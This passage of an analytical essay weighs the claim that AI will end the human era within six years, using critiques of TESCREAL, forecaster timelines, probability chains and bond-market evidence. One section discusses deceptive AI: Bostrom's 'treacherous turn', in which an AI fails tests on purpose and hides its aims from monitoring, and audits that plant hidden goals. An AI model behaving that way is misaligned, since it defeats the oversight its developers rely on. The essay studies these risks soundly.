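The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political charge. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. According to the *TESCREAL* entry from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, it stands for Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism and Longtermism. Cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalists, many of whom gather on LessWrong, study how to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live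 in the far future.

In their 2024 paper on this "bundle", Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people building it. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while the builders talk about "safety" to avoid accountability.

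James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend transhumanism from the political left, answered in 2023 that the idea was a conspiracy theory that lumped together incompatible philosophies. The bundle does include both Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, a blog post hostile to both camps, calls their quarrel "essentially a sectarian disagreement", since both believe that language models will soon have godlike powers. That description fits what they expect better than what they want, because whether to build a machine that might kill everyone is a major disagreement.

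The movements are historically linked. Yudkowsky, for example, took the word "Singularitarian" from an Extropian. But we can't infer what each member believes from links between movements. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes.

Even a complete proof of the eugenic ancestry would not show whether the six-year claim is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which remain valid. Ancestry matters more for deciding whose values an AI should serve and who should be trusted to build it.

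In their paper, Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than on a system that is supposed to do everything. This advice doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Anthony Aguirre gives similar advice in *Keep the Future Human*, although he fears the superintelligence that they regard as a distraction.

### A machine that might always be pretending

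The philosopher John Danaher compares AI with religion to repair the argument for AI risk, not to mock it. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) starts from the problem of evil, using the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The argument is that the fawn's suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably", arguing that God knows far more than people do and might have a reason they can't see.

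Danaher finds the same argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's critics propose keeping an AI in a sealed environment and testing it until they are satisfied it is safe. Bostrom replies that an unfriendly AI would behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls the "treacherous turn". It might fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. In both cases, the believer says that a far greater mind may have purposes that its observable behaviour doesn't reveal.

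This reasoning creates a serious problem for sceptical theists. If any suffering might serve a hidden good, a theist who finds a child bleeding in the woods can't be sure that helping is right. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create a similar problem within AI. If good behaviour is never reassuring, a self-driving car might already be a superintelligence biding its time. Either that is absurd, and Bostrom should weaken his argument, or it is right, and people should shut down all AI research now. Danaher doesn't choose between these options, but says legitimate concerns about AI can easily survive his criticism.

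There is a position between the two. Suppose a loyal AI passes every test, a deceptive one passes each test with probability s, and the tests are independent. If q is the chance of deception before testing, the chance after n passes is:

q·sⁿ ÷ (q·sⁿ + 1 − q)

Starting from a 50 percent chance of deception:

| Chance that a deceiver passes each test | After 10 passes | After 30 passes |
|---|---|---|
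| 100 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 99 percent | 47 percent | 43 percent |
| 90 percent | 26 percent | 4 percent |

Testing is useless only if a deceptive machine never gives itself away. Bostrom's argument depends on something close to this, which is plausible for a mind far beyond ours but much less plausible for the systems that will come before it. The tests also have to differ from one another, because a machine that recognizes one laboratory's tests by their style may use that to pass them all.

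Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings. Bostrom doubts that this would work, since a clever AI might suspect surveillance and adjust its thinking. But the AI would have to form the plan to deceive before it could hide it, and Bostrom allows that the plan may be visible for a brief moment. Developers can save copies of a model throughout its training and search the earlier ones for that moment. They can also test their methods by planting a hidden aim in a model and asking colleagues to find it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, although the model was not a superintelligence trying to defeat them.

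People who fear AI also have to treat evidence consistently. If the break-ins of 2026 are a reason to think AI is more dangerous, a year without break-ins should be a reason, perhaps a small one, to think it is less dangerous.

### Who gains from the belief

In 2013, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi responded that the last people we should ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons" to say yes. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will soon bring utopia, for a price that Sam Altman put at seven trillion dollars.

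If investors think a laboratory has a 5 percent chance of building a machine worth $20 trillion, that chance is worth $1 trillion to them. The laboratory therefore has an incentive to convince them that success is possible and fairly near, even if it isn't likely. Fear can also help sell the product, because a machine that might end the world must be powerful. Religion News Service observes that fears of extinction persuade AI's boosters to spend more on making AGI safe but don't seem to make them reluctant to build it.

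This gives outsiders good reason to discount what company heads say about the first two premises. Suppose a chief executive would have a 90 percent chance of announcing that AGI is near if it were true, and an 80 percent chance if it were false. A listener who thought there was a 50 percent chance that AGI was near should raise that estimate to only about 53 percent after hearing the announcement.

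The incentive is weaker for the third premise. A company gains from a reputation for powerful products, but it gains little from telling customers and regulators that it doesn't know how to control them. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statement is more credible because it goes against his employer's commercial interest.

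Some people have left jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. These people are hard to describe as salesmen, though a warning can also bring fame, donations and readers.

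People's sacrifices for their views are evidence that they are sincere, not that they are right. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper that criticized large language models, and she thinks the talk of superintelligence is a distraction. She and Kokotajlo both made sacrifices for their views, but they disagree about what matters most, so they can't both be right about it.

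Sceptics have interests as well. Floridi, who wrote about GPT-3 with Chiriatti, disclosed that he had sat on two of Google's advisory councils, and Chiriatti worked for IBM at the time. Yann LeCun, who calls language models a dead end, has founded a company to build a different kind of AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who had raised alarms about AI, and its president criticised Musk and Hawking in particular. Companies that want to avoid regulation benefit if lawmakers think the danger is science fiction, and researchers who study present harms compete for some of the same grants as those who study extinction.

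Almost everyone who understands the subject has a stake in it, so ignoring people with a stake would exclude nearly all the experts. Motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. Readers can use METR's published time horizons without much trust in anyone's honesty, because outsiders have reanalysed the data. They have to trust Anthropic much more when it describes how much its own models speed up its research, because the company redacted the most important evidence. Evidence of faith or greed is a reason to check the six-year claim more carefully, but it can't refute the claim.

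## How probable the six-year claim is

The probability of the six-year claim depends on its four premises. Forecasters have estimated dates for events that bear on the first two, but none of the main forecasts includes a date for the end of the human era. Anyone who wants a probability for that has to combine estimates for the separate premises.

### What forecasters have put dates on

Most of these forecasts give a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher"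 for 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Research includes coding, so the project's date for the coder can hardly be later than 2027.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a machine to pass a simple Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one requires it to pass a tougher Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, which takes a robot.

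*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May survey of its expert panel. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers.

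| Who answered | When | Event | Middle estimate | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | first |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | second |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | first |
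| Metaculus | July 2026 | "first general AI system" | October 2032 | first |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 | first |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | first |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | first |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | machines could take over every occupation | 2116 | first |
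| AI Impacts | October 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5 percent chance | third, without a date |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. The requirements for a robot and tougher tests probably account for most of the four years between Metaculus's two dates. The wording of a question can matter even more than its substance. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put those two events 69 years apart.

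But the gap between dates in the late 2020s and dates around 2050 reflects disagreement about the world, not just about definitions. The Institute's AGI is close to the AI Futures Project's "better than top experts at virtually all tasks", yet the Project thinks it might well arrive before 2028, while the Institute's expert panel gives a median of 2050. The panel's true median is later still, because the experts gave only an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since the panel responded before METR's November report on Anthropic. The Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

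Anyone who gives permanent disempowerment a 5 percent chance within a century, as in the last row, can't consistently give it more than 5 percent within six years. The typical researcher in 2023 was therefore far from thinking the six-year claim likely, though many would presumably answer differently now.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier within a year. At the turn of the year, its model put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s, a delay that eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) presented as a new "Timeline for Humanity's End". By August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. On November 10, everyone who wrote the new update said the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

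The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was progressing about 1.9 times as fast as before and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so its help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent.

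An outcome that improbable should make forecasters doubt the measurement as well as their model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the overall pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. With a pace of 1.4 and the same 80 percent share, AI's help would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, which would have surprised hardly anyone. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

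METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. But because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's research, released later in November, found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure.

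Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several other methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of those data. The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. But the company's progress is only about twice as fast as before, so either they greatly overestimate the help they get or something other than their own work limits progress.

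Others also changed their minds. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Lifland worried that people might lose control within three to twelve months. Mother Jones found that most people in AI safety still expected such risks in a few years rather than months. It also noted that their world is small (Cotra and Christiano are married), so these warnings don't count as independent estimates.

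Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* takes a more moderate view. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks losing control during 2027 is realistic but unlikely. His view seems to fit the evidence better than treating 2027 as settled. Even on his estimates, the first premise is considerably more probable than it looked in the summer.

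### Multiplying the premises

The probability that all four premises are true is the product of their probabilities, if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. The cautious and confident figures below are illustrative. The last two columns each change the figure for one premise.

| Premise | Cautious | Confident | Cautious total if this premise alone becomes confident | Confident total if this premise alone becomes cautious |
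|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon matches people at AI research | 60% | 90% | 9% | 37% |
| It reaches superintelligence within a few years | 50% | 85% | 11% | 32% |
| Superintelligence takes control | 30% | 80% | 17% | 21% |
| Nothing delays this past December 2032 | 70% | 90% | 8% | 43% |
| All four | 6% | 55% | | |

The third premise, that a superintelligence would take control, can raise or lower the result most because the two sets differ most about it. If the other three premises were certain, the six-year claim would be exactly as probable as the third premise.

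The November revisions mainly affect the other premises. Suppose someone who held the cautious view now gives the first premise 90 percent. An earlier start also leaves more time for the rest, so she raises the second to 70 percent and the fourth to 85 percent. Her total rises from 6 to 16 percent. If she also raises the third from 30 to 40 percent because she thinks developers would have less time to learn how to control the machine, the total reaches 21 percent.

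Only personal estimates bear directly on the third premise. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if people allowed an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. His estimate assumes that the first two premises are true and that nobody slows down, but it covers decades rather than years. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for extinction within ten years would give at least 6 percent for the first six if the risk were spread evenly. This happens to match the cautious total, but he was estimating only extinction, and the risk is probably not spread evenly.

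### Two ways to get the number wrong

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 percent chance at each stage put his overall chance at about 2 percent, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of steps makes almost anything look improbable.

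The multiple-stage fallacy has three causes. When people estimate the probability of a step, they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, they judge Trump's chances at the fifth stage as if he hadn't survived the first four. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 percent. Finally, they leave out other routes to the same result. Splitting the steps further increases the error from the second cause. If someone divides each of four 80 percent premises into two parts and gives every part 80 percent, the total probability of the same claim falls from 41 to 17 percent.

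The same thing could happen with the six-year claim. Someone judging the fourth premise may think of all the laws that could delay AI, but the premise applies only if superintelligence has already arrived and can take control. By then, most attempts to slow its development must have failed or never happened. They should therefore give the premise a higher probability than they would give to "nothing will delay AI". The claim could also come true by other routes, such as institutions handing over their decisions without any superintelligence, which could add a percentage point or two to its probability.

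AI forecasters might one day make such conditional judgments better than people do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave the following probabilities for events by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

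1. Developers can affordably build advanced AI systems that make plans and understand strategy: 65 percent.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80 percent.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65 percent.
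5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
6. That is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Reviewers who put their own numbers on the same steps got results ranging from 65 percent (Kokotajlo) to less than 0.001 percent (Thorstad). Breaking the estimate into steps showed where the reviewers disagreed but didn't bring their estimates closer together.

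Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps together give about a 10 percent chance that such systems would disempower humanity. The comparison is rough because his systems need not be superintelligent, but using 10 percent for the third premise lowers the cautious total from 6 percent to about 2 percent.

Nate Soares argued in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that survival requires many things to go right. If people needed four successes to survive, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of disaster would be 59 percent. So a writer can make either outcome look unlikely by presenting it as a chain of steps that must all happen. Soares's argument works well for the question of whether AI will ever end the human era, since a disaster people avoid this year could still happen later. It helps the six-year claim less, because the deadline makes that claim a real chain,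 and a long enough delay at any step would make it false.

The opposite mistake is to believe a story because it is vivid. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion and a break together can't be more probable than a break alone.

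A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* carries the same risk for readers, whatever its authors intend. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors had given perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals their fictional AI adopts, because any exact goal is unlikely. The title also misled people about the date. According to a note later added to *AI 2027*, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, but their medians were somewhat later.

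A story in which each step is the most likely one will also usually move too fast. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of taking three months and a 20 percent chance of taking a year. If every step takes its most likely time, the project ends after 30 months. But the average is 48 months, and the chance that no step takes a year is only 11 percent.

With both mistakes in mind, an estimate of 2 to 20 percent seems reasonable for the six-year claim. A higher estimate needs strong evidence that a superintelligence would take control, which nobody has yet.

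### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake on the future, so economists have looked for signs of their expectations in bond prices. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that an expectation of either extinction or explosive growth would raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. People who expect to be much richer soon would rather spend now, or borrow. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version:

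real interest rate = ρ + θ·g + h

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. If θ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 30 percent a year adds 28 percentage points to the rate. A 55 percent chance of extinction within six years, spread evenly, adds about 13 points, while a 6 percent chance adds about one.

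The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds stayed at roughly 2 percent through 2025. If the model is right, investors gave no credence to the confident set's 55 percent as a chance of extinction. The yield can't rule out a 6 percent chance, because a one-point difference is well within its ordinary variation. It rose from about minus 1 percent in 2021 to more than 2 percent in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI.

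A common reply is that investors who expect extinction have no reason to bet on it, because nobody can collect winnings after the world ends. Chow and his co-authors answer that such investors could borrow now and enjoy the money while they are alive. That works in principle, but few people can borrow large sums against future income alone. Investors may also not have thought about the risk, much as share prices barely reacted to Covid until late February 2020. Fear of AI could even lower interest rates, because workers who expect to lose their jobs to machines may save more, especially if they think owning capital will soon be the only way to earn an income.

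Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas the theory predicts that they would rise if each release made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner.

Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that most investors didn't expect extinction or explosive growth soon. They are weaker evidence of whether those investors were right, and almost no evidence for or against a loss of control that left people alive and the economy growing normally.

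### The bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against AI passing his exams, paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether unaligned AI will end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended. If it hasn't ended by that date, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet amounts to a thirteen-year loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5 percent above inflation, which he repays only if the world survives. Someone who could otherwise borrow at 2 percent above inflation would expect to gain from it only if they thought the world had at least a 35 percent chance of ending in that time. But Yudkowsky said, half-jokingly, that he also wanted to use Caplan's record of winning bets to help humanity survive, and $100 is too little to be good evidence of anyone's beliefs.

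The bet can't settle the six-year claim either. It ends almost three years before the claim's deadline, and it is about the end of the world rather than the loss of control. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Caplan would win his $200 two years after people lost control and about six months before the AI killed them.

### "Will end" and "might end"

A person should be at least 90 percent sure before saying that the human era will end within six years. That requires a probability of about 97 percent for each of the four premises, which is higher than any figure in the confident set. The claim as worded is therefore unsupported, even for someone who found the November evidence persuasive. Reports of that evidence usually make a weaker claim. According to the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That is the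 early end of a range, and the headline doesn't mention the end of the human era.

How probable people think the claim is should affect how they plan. Someone certain that the human era will end by 2032 has little reason to save for a pension in 2050, but someone who gives it a 10 percent chance should save almost as much as before, because the pension still has a 90 percent chance of being useful.

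Precautions can be worthwhile even when a disaster is unlikely. If the risk of losing control of AI were 10 percent, a precaution that cut it by a tenth would lower it by one percentage point. Even if only one loss of control in ten killed everybody, that would prevent about 8.3 million expected deaths. Reporting serious incidents, protecting models from theft and giving outside evaluators access are small burdens by comparison. A ban lasting many years is harder to justify this way because it could also delay cures for diseases that kill millions.

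A person who acts on a 10 percent chance also has to plan for the other 90 percent. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it depends on everything happening in 2027. A laboratory that spent its whole safety budget on an emergency in 2027 would have none left if the dangerous system arrived in 2035.
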